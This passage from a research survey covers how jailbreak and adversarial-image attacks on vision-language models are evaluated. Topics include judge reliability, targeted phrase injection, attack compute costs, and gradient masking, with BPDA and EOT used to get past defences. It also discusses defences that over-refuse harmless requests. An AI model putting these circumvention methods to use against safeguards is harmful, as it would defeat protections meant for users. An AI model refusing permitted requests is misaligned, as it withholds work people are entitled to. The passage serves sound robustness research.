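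Attacks can also produce replies unlike those used to test the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges with human labels on replies from text models under attack. The judges did only slightly better than chance on sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. However, people had labelled only replies that another judge had flagged. This left out the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right, so the judges' accuracy on all replies would be higher.

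The judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, which limits what an evaluator can learn by swapping one judge for another. In *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* (2026), an attack's success rate was similar with two different judges (82.0% and 81.1%), but both could have made the same mistakes.

### Changed replies and chosen replies

A third party who plants an image often wants the model to write something in particular. For this attacker, merely changing the model's output is not a success. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) measured separately whether the output changed and whether the model wrote what the attacker wanted.

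The researchers chose seven target phrases, including a web address, an advertisement and a false claim about an election. For each phrase, they used Rahmatullaev and colleagues' universal attack to optimise an image on two, three and four VLMs at once, which gave 21 images. AnyAttack, a trained network, converted each image into a perturbation of at most 16/255, which they added to seven ordinary pictures. They then asked the VLMs 15 harmless questions about each of the 147 altered pictures and compared the replies with those for the originals. The models always chose the most likely next token, so random sampling could not account for the differences.

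A program measured how much the wording had changed. A judge model then rated how far the content had changed and whether anything related to the target phrase had appeared. Across 6,615 pairs of replies, the rates were:

| What happened | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The wording changed noticeably | 66.4% |
| The content changed substantially or completely | 46.6% |
| Anything related to the target appeared | 0.756% |
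| The target or something of the same kind appeared | 0.287% |
| The target appeared word for word, or nearly so | 0.030% |

The last row represents two replies. In one, a VLM asked to transcribe a screenshot of code instead described a web browser and wrote out the attacker's web address. A reply of "the same kind" might describe account numbers and bank names when the target phrase asked for a card number.

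The 66.4% is an average over very different models. Three of the four VLMs changed their wording in almost every case, while BLIP-2, which accounts for a third of the pairs, never changed its reply. Liu and Lao suggest that BLIP-2's narrow connector, which compresses the image into 32 vectors, may filter out the attack. But they also note that BLIP-2 repeated the question for both original and altered pictures, so its unchanged replies don't show whether it resists the attack. Excluding BLIP-2 would raise the first figure in the table to 99.5% and the third to 1.1%, leaving their ratio at about 88 to 1.

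*VisInject* shows that an attack can disrupt nearly every reply and still almost never produce its target phrase. It does not show that attackers can rarely get a chosen phrase, because the AnyAttack step seems to keep a target's general subject but lose its wording, and nobody optimised the final images on the VLMs. Bailey and colleagues' images, optimised directly on LLaVA, almost always produced the chosen sentence with half the pixel budget. The *VisInject* judge also needs more checking, because the "human" labels used to validate it came from another language model, Claude Opus 4.7.

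### Replies that neither refuse nor comply

A jailbreak test has a similar problem when a model misunderstands the request or talks about something else. *Seeing the Threat* (Ren, Dras and Naseem, 2025) scores replies in two stages. A judge model first sorts them into refusals, replies that don't follow the instruction, and successful attacks. It then rates from 1 to 5 how fully each successful reply meets the harmful request, and separates flat refusals from softer or partial ones. The judge scores every reply three times, and the paper uses the majority result.

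They tried the scheme on four VLMs and four sets of requests, most of which put some of the harmful content in the picture. The last column below shows the success rate under the older rule that anything other than a refusal is a success:

| Model | Refused | Did not follow | Complied | Anything but a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL 2.5 | 42% | 1% | 57% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 39% | 1% | 59% | 60% |
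| LLaVA-1.5 | 36% | 15% | 48% | 63% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 20% | 76% | 4% | 80% |

Llama is the easiest model to jailbreak under the older rule and by far the hardest under the new one. The main problem is that three-quarters of the time Llama failed to do what the prompt asked, which neither jailbreak rate shows. It often mistook harmless questions about an image for requests to identify somebody.

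The second stage is useful because a model that rarely gives harmful replies can still give severe ones. On AdvBench, InternVL complied with only 2% of requests, but those replies scored an average of 0.90 out of 1 for how fully they met the request.

Some replies count as successes only because an ordinary question is labeled harmful in the test set. Among these questions, Ren and colleagues found requests for a high blood pressure remedy and retirement savings advice. Excluding professional advice of this kind lowered both the success rates and the severity scores.

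A defence can also change replies in ways that lead the judge to misclassify them. Circuit breakers often make a model produce gibberish full of special characters, and Rando and colleagues found that their judge sometimes scored this as a successful jailbreak. They excluded any reply from a circuit-breaker model that contained more than 15 special characters, not counting common punctuation such as commas and full stops. They also used a second judge to count refusals. A separate count matters because a reply can be neither unsafe nor a refusal. On the undefended model, at least 20% of replies were neither, even without an attack.

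The rule is easy to reproduce, but it can be wrong in both directions. Gibberish made of ordinary words passes the filter. A harmful reply that contains computer code could easily exceed 15 special characters, so the filter would remove a real success. Applying the rule only to the defended model means such errors can only favour the defence. An evaluator can reduce these risks by filtering both models' replies in the same way, reading the excluded replies and reporting the success rate with and without the filter.

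Gibberish is at least a safe response to a harmful request. But if the defended model also produces gibberish when someone asks a harmless question, it is useless despite its low attack success rate.

### Questions about the attacked object

An image can damage a model's answers to one question and leave its answers to another intact. Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*, showed this on early VLMs. They attacked only the vision encoder, pushing each image away from a text description of its main object or of the whole scene. For LLaVA-1.5, PGD at ε = 8/255 had these effects:

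| Task | Original images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a caption that identifies the image | 36.6% | 13.1% |
| Naming the main object | 87.5% | 48.3% |
| Questions about photographs (VQAv2) | 78.4% | 64.4% |
| School science questions (ScienceQA) | 71.6% | 68.8% |

In one example, an attack on a picture of a plane made LLaVA get the plane's colour wrong, but the model still answered correctly when asked whether it was sunset. Across VQAv2, accuracy fell most on questions beginning with "what" and least on questions beginning with words such as "is" or "can". The researchers conclude that models are robust when a question doesn't concern the attacked object. Guessing may explain part of the difference, since a model can get about half of all yes-or-no questions right without using the image.

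Many of the science questions can be answered from their text alone. Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues showed an extreme case of this by adding a description of the correct object to the prompt. Under their strongest APGD attack, the encoder's own accuracy was 0.01%. BLIP-2 was almost certainly answering from the text, because it still named the object correctly 98.4% of the time, slightly more often than on the original images.

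A high score under attack can mean that the model didn't need the picture. An evaluator can check this by replacing each picture with a blank one. If LLaVA scored 65% on the science questions with blank pictures, its 68.8% under attack would be very little evidence of robust vision. The attack also has to target the question, since an image optimised to hide a plane is a weak test of whether a model can identify a sunset.

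### One reply or many

Language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same image and prompt can produce different replies. Many evaluations instead use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. This makes results easy to reproduce but can hide attacks that succeed only some of the time. If a model starts with a refusal 95% of the time and complies the other 5%, greedy decoding will normally produce only the refusal.

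A user can ask again, as with the random defences described earlier. If each reply independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 replies is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. For the same model and attack, a paper would therefore report 5% if it counts single replies and about 64% if it counts success in any of 20 replies.

Converting the average success rate for single replies into the rate at which at least one of 20 replies succeeds is valid only if every request has the same chance of success. If an attack always works on 5% of requests and never on the rest, both rates are 5%. An evaluator who wants the 20-reply rate therefore has to draw 20 replies for each request.

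Repeated sampling also gives the judge more chances to raise a false alarm. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, the chance that it flags at least one is about 18% for 20 harmless replies and about 63% for 100. Best-of-N, a text attack tested in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In the paper's main example, it had the highest success rate of the attacks before correcting for the judge's precision and the lowest afterwards. The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first.

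*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) describes a more cautious way to decide whether any of five replies counts as a success. Three judges score each reply, with a separate category for misunderstandings, and the lowest score is used when they can't agree. All three agreed 84.3% of the time. Only 3.8% of the disagreements were between refusal and compliance, while 35.4% were between misunderstanding and compliance. The difficult decision was usually whether an answer was useful, which a search for refusal phrases can't determine.

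### What to report with the success rate

A defence paper also needs to report the model's performance on unaltered images, with and without the defence. Robust accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy, and a defence may lower both. For instance, the hardened TeCoA encoder lowered LLaVA's caption score even without an attack. For jailbreaks, the paper should also report the success rate without an attack, since some models comply with many harmful requests anyway.

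A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Evaluators therefore also need to measure how often the defended model refuses harmless requests, including ones that resemble the harmful requests in topic or wording. They should count gibberish and irrelevant answers to these requests as failures too, because the refusal rate doesn't include them.

The judge's precision and recall should be estimated from human labels on replies from the same experiment, with separate samples for the defended and undefended models. People need to label some of the replies the judge passed as safe, as well as those it flagged, to estimate how many successful attacks it missed. Readers also need the exact definition of success, the decoding settings and the number of replies per request. Publishing the replies lets others rescore them under a different definition, as anyone can now do with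 Liu and Lao's 6,615 pairs.

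## Comparing the cost and strength of attacks

An attack that fails after ten steps is weaker evidence of robustness than one that fails after a thousand, so readers need to know how much work went into an attack to interpret its success rate. Researchers measure that work in several units, and two attacks that require the same amount of work in one unit can differ more than twentyfold in another.

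### Units of cost

| Unit | What it counts | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Step | One update of the image | How many models run in each update, how often, and how large they are |
| Forward or backward pass | One run of a model, or one gradient computed back through it | The size of the model and the length of its input |
| FLOP (floating-point operation) | One addition or multiplication | Delays in moving data, and whether the work can run in parallel |
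| Query | One input sent to the target | All the computing the attacker does elsewhere |
| Memory | The most GPU memory needed at once | How long the attack needs it |
| Wall-clock time | The time from start to finish | The hardware and the quality of the code |

A forward pass through a language model takes about two FLOPs per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 9.5 trillion FLOPs (9.5 TFLOPs) to process 676 tokens. During training, a backward pass takes about twice as many FLOPs as a forward pass because it computes gradients for both the weights and the inputs. An attacker doesn't change the weights and needs only the input gradients, so Shahgir and colleagues count a backward pass through a frozen encoder as equal to a forward pass.

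They also show that attacks with the same number of steps can need very different amounts of compute. They ran three attacks for 300 steps each, using the same three public encoders. Two of the attacks used about 57 TFLOPs per image. The third, M-Attack-V2, used 1,366 TFLOPs because it processes ten crops of the picture and several target images at every step. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026), in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, ran seven white-box attacks for 1,000 gradient steps each and found a similar spread. On LLaVA-1.5, the most compute-intensive attack needed about 24 times as many FLOPs as the least. They advise comparing FLOPs only between attacks on the same VLM, since image resolution and the number of visual tokens also affect the total.

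Counting forward and backward passes is more precise than counting steps, but the word "query" can be confusing. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) counts each pass as a query, whereas in a test of a commercial product a query usually means one request to the company's server. A transfer attack may send only one such request after thousands of passes through other models.

The count of computation also has to include every model the attacker runs. *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* describes training a language model to write jailbreaks that come with generated pictures. Making the pictures took 96.7% of the training computation, so counting only the language models would have left out nearly all of it.

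### Success as a curve

A single success rate describes an attack at only one budget. Plotting success against budget also shows whether the attack was still improving when it stopped and whether another attack would have overtaken it.

Cinà and colleagues draw such curves for attacks on image classifiers, with the perturbation budget on the horizontal axis and robust accuracy on the vertical. To keep the comparison fair, they wrap the classifier in a counter that records every pass and stops the attack at a fixed limit. They then build a combined attack by taking, for each image, the smallest successful change that any of the attacks found. An attack's score depends on how close its curve comes to the combined one:

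$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}$$

Here $\rho$ is the accuracy on clean images, $\varepsilon_0$ is the budget at which the combined attack brings accuracy to zero, and $A$ and $A^*$ are the areas under the two curves up to that budget. Suppose clean accuracy is 0.8 and $\varepsilon_0$ is 8 steps out of 255, so $\rho\,\varepsilon_0 = 6.4$. If the combined attack leaves an area of 2.4 and the tested attack leaves 3.4, the score is 3.0/4.0, or 0.75. A score of 1 means no other attack in the collection did better, though a better one may exist outside it.

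The researchers tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and found five programming errors. Different implementations of the same attack sometimes gave very different results, and many returned the last image they computed instead of the best one. An attack's name and number of steps are therefore not enough to establish its strength.

The horizontal axis can also show computation. PRAFAttack alters an image to bring its features closer to those of a target picture. Shahgir and colleagues report its success rates with and without a starting point proposed by a trained network (the generator). The rates below are averages over six open VLMs at ε = 16/255. The amounts of computation for 50 and 600 steps are scaled from the published figure for 300 steps.

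| Attack | TFLOPs per image | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 0.4 | 53.4% |
| Generator, then 50 steps of PRAFAttack | 10 | 63.4% |
| PRAFAttack, 300 steps | 57 | 61.6% |
| Generator, then 300 steps of PRAFAttack | 57 | 69.0% |
| PRAFAttack, 600 steps | 114 | 66.8% |
| Generator, then 600 steps of PRAFAttack | 114 | 70.2% |
| M-Attack-V2, 300 steps | 1,366 | 50.5% |

The attack that takes the most computation in the table is the least successful. PRAFAttack gained 5.2 percentage points when it ran for 600 steps instead of 300, so it had not reached its limit at 300. With the generator, doubling the steps added only 1.2 points.

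Two curves are comparable only if the pixel budget, the prompts, the attacker's goal and the judge are the same. Halving the pixel budget to 8/255 cut PRAFAttack's success rate from 61.6% to 22.5%. Doubling the number of steps had a far smaller effect. Switching between the two judge models described earlier changed one attack's success rate by about ten points, which is also more than the extra 300 steps did.

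The attack's goal matters just as much. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) attacked Phi-3.5-Vision with changes of up to about 13/255. Only 2% of their images made the model describe a chosen target picture, but 93% made it misdescribe the original. They call the model highly robust to the targeted attack, but the 93% figure matters more to a defender who needs correct descriptions.

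### Images against text on Chameleon

Text attacks are a useful comparison because a malicious user can usually choose between text and images. Rando and colleagues compared their jailbreak images for Chameleon with GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), a white-box attack that optimises a short string of tokens. At each step, GCG uses one backward pass to find promising replacements for its tokens, then runs a forward pass on each of several hundred candidate strings and keeps the best.

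Both attacks needed about 100 steps when they succeeded. Rando and colleagues counted one unit for each token in a forward pass and three for each token in a backward pass. A jailbreak image fills 1,024 tokens and needs one pass in each direction per step:

$$100 \times 1{,}024 \times (1 + 3) = 409{,}600$$

They round this to 400,000. GCG used 20 tokens and 512 candidates:

$$100 \times 20 \times 512 + 3 \times 100 \times 20 = 1{,}024{,}000 + 6{,}000 = 1{,}030{,}000$$

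Their published total for GCG is 1,060,000. It includes about 20,000 backward token operations, but 100 backward passes over 20 tokens make only 2,000. The correction hardly matters, since it lowers the ratio of text cost to image cost from 2.7 to 2.5. (Chameleon-7B needs about 14 billion FLOPs per unit, so the image costs roughly 5,700 TFLOPs and the text 14,400.)

Other choices affect the ratio much more. Each row below the second changes one assumption in the corrected count:

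| Assumption | Image | Text | Text ÷ image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published count | 400,000 | 1,060,000 | 2.7 |
| Corrected count | 410,000 | 1,030,000 | 2.5 |
| A backward pass costs the same as a forward pass | 205,000 | 1,026,000 | 5.0 |
| Each pass includes 80 tokens of request and target reply | 442,000 | 5,150,000 | 11.7 |
| Both attacks run for their maximum number of steps | 2,048,000 | 2,060,000 | 1.0 |
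| GCG tries 128 candidates per step | 410,000 | 262,000 | 0.6 |

The published count leaves out the request and the target reply, which the model also has to process. Counting them adds less than a tenth to the image's 1,024 tokens but multiplies GCG's 20 tokens by five, and GCG processes them again for every candidate. An efficient implementation can avoid some of this repeated processing by storing the model's intermediate results for text before the changing tokens.

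Image attacks ran for at most 500 steps and GCG attacks for at most 200. A failed attempt uses all its steps, which a count based only on successes leaves out. The last row assumes that GCG would still need only 100 steps with fewer candidates, which may be too optimistic. Rando and colleagues note that they tuned neither method for efficiency.

The count also omits the image tokenizer's computation at each step, the training of the shortcut that replaces the rounding step, and the search for a softmax temperature that works. The threefold saving in the abstract is therefore a rough estimate for one pair of settings. It is safer to conclude that optimising 1,024 image tokens need not take much more computation than optimising 20 text tokens, because a gradient can improve all the pixels at once.

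The success rates also need correcting. The image attack succeeded on 57 of the 80 requests (71.3%) and GCG on 51 (63.8%), but the images were scored with the shortcut in place. With the real tokenizer, the image attack succeeded on only 38. GCG changes only text, so the shortcut doesn't affect it. The text attack was therefore stronger against the version of Chameleon that people would use, and an evaluator who tested only images would have underestimated what a malicious user could do.

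### What encoder-only attacks save

Encoder-only attacks skip the language model, usually the largest part of a VLM. Mei and colleagues timed their version, VEAttack, on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The caption scores and times below are for the COCO photographs:

| Attack | Caption score | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 1.3 |
| APGD through the whole model | 13.1 | 25.5 |
| Several whole-model attacks combined | 3.1 | 41.9 |
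| VT-Attack, 1,000 steps | 12.2 | 65.0 |
| VEAttack, 4/255, 100 steps | 7.1 | 8.5 |
| VEAttack, 8/255, 50 steps | 5.5 | 5.3 |

Mei and colleagues report that VEAttack is about 8 times faster than the combined white-box attack and about 13 times faster than VT-Attack, which also perturbs only the encoder's output. Both figures are for the 50-step version in the last row, which makes up for its fewer steps with a larger pixel budget. With 100 steps at 4/255, VEAttack is about 5 times faster than the combined attack and 8 times faster than VT-Attack on COCO. Mei and colleagues estimated the white-box times by scaling up from a subset of the images.

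The FLOP figures in the same comparison are less useful because they can't be the total compute for each attack. Both versions of VEAttack have a figure of 2.59 TFLOPs, although one takes twice as many steps.

VEAttack saves even more time when an evaluator tests several tasks, because the same images work for all of them. It reduced performance by 84.4% after only ten steps, but the combined white-box attack still did more damage. VEAttack is a good first test, but it can't replace the slower attack when the slower attack finds failures that VEAttack misses.

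Zini and colleagues measured a larger difference on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, using one 80 GB H100 GPU. Their encoder-only attack produced an adversarial image in about 100 seconds, while an attack through the whole model ran for more than 20 minutes without succeeding. Across this model and Granite-Vision, the encoder-only attack used 13–16% of the GPU's memory (roughly 10–13 GB), and the whole-model attack used 44–47% (roughly 35–38 GB). An evaluator could therefore run the encoder-only attack on a much cheaper GPU.

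The time difference is harder to interpret because the slower attack never succeeded. The encoder holds 18% of the VLM's parameters, but it processes four image vectors for every visual token the language model receives. By a rough parameter count, it therefore does nearly half the computation on the image, so skipping the language model should only about halve the computation per step. The rest of the difference must come from the number of steps, the loss or the implementation. Cui and colleagues succeeded with a whole-model attack on the related Qwen2-VL, so a poorly tuned attack is a plausible explanation.

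### Fixed costs and costs per image

Some attacks take little compute per image only because someone has already done a lot of computation in preparation. If the preparation takes $F$ units of compute and each image then takes $v$, the average per image over $n$ images is $F/n + v$. The $F/n$ term shrinks as the attacker makes more images.

Shahgir and colleagues' generator is a clear example. They trained it on pairs of source and target pictures to propose a perturbation in four passes. One training example costs

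$$3 \times 4 \times 0.071 + 2 \times 4 \times 0.090 = 1.572 \text{ TFLOPs}$$

A forward pass through the generator takes 0.071 TFLOPs. Training triples this because the backward pass takes twice as much compute as the forward pass. A forward pass through the three encoders takes 0.090 TFLOPs, which training only doubles because their weights are frozen. Over 8.192 million examples, the total comes to 12.88 EFLOPs, compared with the 13.1 EFLOPs the researchers measured.

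To see when this pays off, they used a stronger version of PRAFAttack with five encoders, where 300 steps cost 893.3 TFLOPs per image. About 100 steps from the generator's starting point, costing 297.8 TFLOPs, do as well as 300 from a random start. Running the generator adds 0.37. The number of images needed to repay the training is therefore

$$n = \frac{13{,}100{,}000}{893.3 - 297.8 - 0.37} = \frac{13{,}100{,}000}{595.13} \approx 22{,}000$$

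The number of images needed to offset the compute used to train the generator depends heavily on the attack. With the three-encoder version, which uses less compute, 50 steps starting from the generator's output did slightly better than 300 from a random start. This saves only about 47 TFLOPs per image, so offsetting the training compute takes about 278,000 images.

For a typical evaluation with 1,000 images, training the generator would add 13,100 TFLOPs per image, about 15 times the compute of the full five-encoder attack. But the researchers have published the trained generator, so the next user needs only 0.37 TFLOPs to run it. The training compute matters to someone deciding whether to train a generator, but a defender should assume that attackers can download one.

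Universal jailbreak images similarly spread their computation across many requests. With the shortcut, Rando and colleagues' image trained on ten requests did about as well on 80 unseen requests as a separate image for each (72.5% and 70.0%). If every step covers all ten requests and both methods run for the same number of steps, the universal image takes as much computation as ten separate images, or an eighth of the computation for 80. Using it on another request requires no further optimisation.

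### Computational pressure

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, turn these ideas into a standard measurement. Their "computational pressure" is the number of FLOPs an attack has spent after a given number of steps, averaged over all requests. An attempt stops adding to the cost once it succeeds. Attempt $i$ runs for $s_i$ steps, stopping when it succeeds or reaches the limit of $\lambda$ steps. If step $t$ costs $c_t$, the average cost over $n$ requests is

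$$C(\lambda) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_{s_i}\right)$$

They plot this against the share of requests that have succeeded by then. Suppose there are four requests and each step uses 10 TFLOPs per request. One request succeeds at step 1, one at step 2 and one at step 4, and the last never succeeds. After two steps, half the requests have succeeded and the average compute is (10 + 20 + 20 + 20)/4 = 17.5 TFLOPs, which is the "compute to 50% risk". After four steps, the success rate is 75% and the average compute is 27.5 TFLOPs.

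Ehghaghi and colleagues developed and tested the method on text attacks, and they leave VLMs for future work. They compared GCG with JailBroken, which inserts requests into ready-made templates, on several sizes of the text model Qwen2.5:

| Attack and model size | Compute to 50% risk | Success within ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 TFLOPs | 99% |
| GCG, 7 billion | 399.7 TFLOPs | 73% |
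| Templates, 0.5 billion | 8.2 TFLOPs | 99% |
| Templates, 7 billion | 22.8 TFLOPs | 94% |

Breaking the larger model, which has 7 billion parameters, with GCG takes 20 times as much compute as breaking the smaller one. Most of the increase comes from the model's size, because it is about 15 times as large and each GCG step therefore takes about 15 times as much compute. An attacker who uses templates instead can avoid almost all of this increase.

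Which of two models is more robust can also depend on the attack budget. Under PAIR, an attack in which another language model rewrites the prompt, Qwen3-4B was more robust than its safety-trained version at small budgets and less robust at large ones. A test at a single budget could therefore have made either model look more robust.

The researchers record an attack's cost as infinite if it doesn't reach a 50% success rate within ten steps. Ten steps is very few for GCG, which Rando and colleagues allowed 200. GCG's cost against Qwen3-4B is infinite by this measure, even though its success rate is 36%.

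For an image attack on an adapter-based model, the cost of one step is approximately

$$c = K \times (1 + b) \times 2\,(N_E L_E + N_M L_M)$$

The encoder has $N_E$ parameters and processes $L_E$ tokens, and the language model has $N_M$ parameters and processes $L_M$ tokens. A backward pass takes $b$ times as much compute as a forward pass, and $K$ is the number of random draws averaged at each step. Suppose an encoder has 300 million parameters and processes 576 patches, and a language model has 7 billion parameters and processes those 576 visual tokens and 100 text tokens. With $b = 1$ and $K = 1$, a step takes about 20 TFLOPs and 500 steps take about 10,000. To draw the curve, the evaluator would save the image after, for example, 10, 50, 100 and 500 steps, and have the judge score the replies to each saved image.

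An encoder-only step in this example takes about 0.7 TFLOPs, or 28 times less. Yet VEAttack was only three times as fast as APGD in Mei and colleagues' 100-step test. This may be because a small network leaves much of a GPU idle, and Zini and colleagues observed lower GPU use with their encoder-only attack. FLOPs are better for comparing results from different laboratories, but an evaluator planning a week of tests needs to know the running times.

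### What a low success rate means at a stated budget

If the judge is reliable, a measured success rate is a lower bound for the best attacker with the same budget. For example, if an attack succeeds 5% of the time after 500 steps at ε = 8/255, the best attacker with that budget would succeed at least that often. The compute an attack uses is likewise an upper bound on the compute required. If an attack uses 10,000 TFLOPs to reach 50% success, the most efficient attack needs at most that much to reach 50% and may need far less.

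Giving a poor attack more compute doesn't necessarily help. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) compared five text attacks on ten models behind a filter that rejects unnatural text, adapting every attack to the filter. A random search combined with a prompt template averaged 82% success and used the fewest FLOPs, while GCG, which uses gradients, averaged 24%. An evaluator who had used the whole compute budget on GCG would have concluded that the models were much safer than they were.

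Researchers disagree about whether a defence deserves credit for making attacks expensive. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that it does, because real attackers have limited budgets and will give up if an attack costs more than it is worth. Boreiko and colleagues warn that a defence can make attacks take more computation without making the model more robust, which is one reason they chose a filter that attackers can run with little computation. Both positions are reasonable, but they apply to different questions. A company can take cost into account when estimating next month's misuse, but robust accuracy is defined without a limit on the attacker's computation. The generator and the universal images also show how quickly an attack that took one person a lot of computation to find can become one that anyone can run with little.

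A fixed FLOP budget can also make a defence look stronger than it is. In the example above, 10,000 TFLOPs allows 500 steps. If a random defence forces the attacker to average 20 draws per step, the same budget allows only 25 steps, and the attack may succeed less often simply because the search ends early. To test robustness, the evaluator should give the attack enough computation to complete as many useful steps as it did on the undefended model, and report the extra computation separately.

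An attack that takes little compute is enough to refute a robustness claim if it succeeds. If a defence is supposed to keep 60% accuracy at ε = 4/255 and an encoder-only attack lowers it to 10% within that budget, the claim is false, and an attack that takes more compute could only lower the figure further. A small sample may also be enough. If an attack's true success rate were 5%, it would succeed on ten or more of 50 randomly chosen requests in only about one in 6,000 such tests.

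Evaluators can therefore start with the attacks that need the fewest resources and stop as soon as one disproves the defence's claim, provided that the attack stays within the claimed limits and they score it on the complete defended system. If all these attacks fail, the claim is still unresolved, and evaluators have to try whole-model and adaptive attacks.

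## Recognising when an attack has failed and the model is not robust

Even with plenty of computation, an attack can fail on a model that is easy to fool if the gradients it follows don't lead towards the adversarial images within the perturbation budget. Researchers call this gradient masking. A masked model and a robust one both keep high accuracy under such an attack, so the evaluator needs other evidence to tell them apart.

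### A misleading loss curve

Suppose an attacker can change an image in only one direction, by up to six steps either way. The question has two possible answers, and the attacker wants to raise the loss on the correct one. The model answers wrongly once this loss exceeds 0.69, which is where the probability of the correct answer drops below 50%. Three models might have these losses (the numbers are invented):

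| Change to the image | −6 | −3 | 0 | +1 | +3 | +6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 2.50 | 3.00 |
| Robust model | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Masked model | 3.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

On the undefended model, the loss rises to the right, and a single step in that direction is enough to make the model answer wrongly. The robust model never answers wrongly. On the masked model, the loss also rises to the right at first, so PGD moves to +1 and stays near there because going further lowers the loss. PGD therefore never reaches the image at −6, which the model gets badly wrong.

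Real networks show similar curves. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) started from small photographs and recorded the loss while moving in the gradient's direction. The loss rose quickly and stayed high on undefended models, and rose much less on robust ones. On masked models, it rose sharply close to the original picture and then fell rapidly.

### Shattered, random and vanishing gradients

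Athalye and colleagues identified three ways a defence's design can mask gradients. They examined nine defences from a 2018 conference whose designers claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masking, and the researchers broke six of these completely and the seventh partially.

A shattered gradient is missing or incorrect because a step isn't differentiable, such as rounding to a codebook, or because of numerical errors. Attackers usually get around this with BPDA. A random gradient changes with the defence's random choices, which attackers usually handle with EOT.

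Vanishing and exploding gradients, which are of little use to an attacker, occur when a defence runs a network many times in a row, feeding each output into the next run. A hundred runs shrink the gradient to about two ten-billionths of its original size if each run multiplies it by 0.8, and enlarge it about 83 million times if each run multiplies it by 1.2.

PixelDefend, one of the nine defences, used a generative model to move each picture towards a more probable one before classifying it. Its designers reported 46% accuracy against perturbations of about 8/255. They dismissed attacking the whole system end to end, partly because they expected the gradients to vanish. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to skip the long computation on the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 9%.

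They also describe a way to avoid differentiating through the cleaning step at all. Let $g$ be the cleaning step and $f$ the classifier. The attacker looks for a differentiable function $h$ whose outputs are images that cleaning leaves unchanged, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$ for every $z$. Then

$$f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z))$$

and the attacker can search over $z$ with ordinary gradients.

Training can also produce masking in a network that has no such component, as in the next example. Reading the defence's code is therefore not enough to rule masking out.

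### Why robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget

The simplest check compares results at different pixel budgets. Let $B_\varepsilon(x)$ be the set of images the attacker may use at budget ε. If $\varepsilon_1 \le \varepsilon_2$, every image within $\varepsilon_1$ of the original is also within $\varepsilon_2$ of it, so $B_{\varepsilon_1}(x)$ lies inside $B_{\varepsilon_2}(x)$. A minimum over a larger set can't be higher than a minimum over part of it:

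$$\min_{x' \in B_{\varepsilon_2}(x)} \mathbf{1}\{F(x') = y\} \;\le\; \min_{x' \in B_{\varepsilon_1}(x)} \mathbf{1}\{F(x') = y\}$$

Averaging over all the test images gives $R(\varepsilon_2) \le R(\varepsilon_1)$. Setting $\varepsilon_1 = 0$ also shows that robust accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy.

If measured accuracy rises with the budget, the attack has therefore missed adversarial images that it had already found at the smaller budget. (On a small test set or a random defence, a rise of a point or two may just be sampling noise.)

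One of Gomes's networks was more accurate under attack than on ordinary images, and its accuracy rose further when the attack budget increased. Gomes trained it on images from a one-step attack, which moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction of the gradient's sign. The network's accuracy was 71.0% on ordinary images, 77.0% under the same kind of attack at 8/255, and 88.5% at 16/255. PGD with 25 steps reduced its accuracy to 0% at both budgets. One likely explanation is that the one-step attack uses the correct answer to compute its step, and the network had learned to identify the answer from the pattern this leaves in the image.

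### Other warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list several more signs of masking, most based on the same logic. An attacker with more options should do at least as well as one with fewer, so if the attack with fewer options succeeds more often, something is wrong with the attack that has more.

A one-step attack should not beat PGD, because PGD can take many steps and correct its course. If it does, PGD is probably stuck on a small hump in the loss that a single long step jumps over. The absence of this sign proves little, as Gomes's network shows. PGD easily beat the one-step attack on that network, but a designer who had tried only the one-step attack would have reported 88.5% accuracy.

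Transferred images should not do more damage than white-box ones either, since an attacker with the weights can use images from any source. This sign of a failed attack appeared in the designers' own results for thermometer encoding, the defence with rows of ones and zeros. Their white-box attack left 80% accuracy, while images computed on another model left 67%. Mei and colleagues found the same sign in a VLM. When LLaVA used the FARE encoder, images computed on the TeCoA encoder damaged its captions more than images computed on FARE itself.

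In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues recommend making these comparisons for each image as well as on average. A white-box attack may succeed more often than a transfer attack overall and still fail on some images where the transfer attack succeeds. Those images can help the evaluator find out what is going wrong.

Random search should not find adversarial images when a gradient attack finds none, because a search guided by useful gradients should find them easily. In a robust model, adversarial images are usually so rare that even 100,000 random images within the budget include none. Attacks that estimate the slope from the model's outputs, without using its gradients, are a stricter version of this test. However, according to the 2019 guide, these attacks tend to fail on randomised defences, so their failure there does not show that the model is robust.

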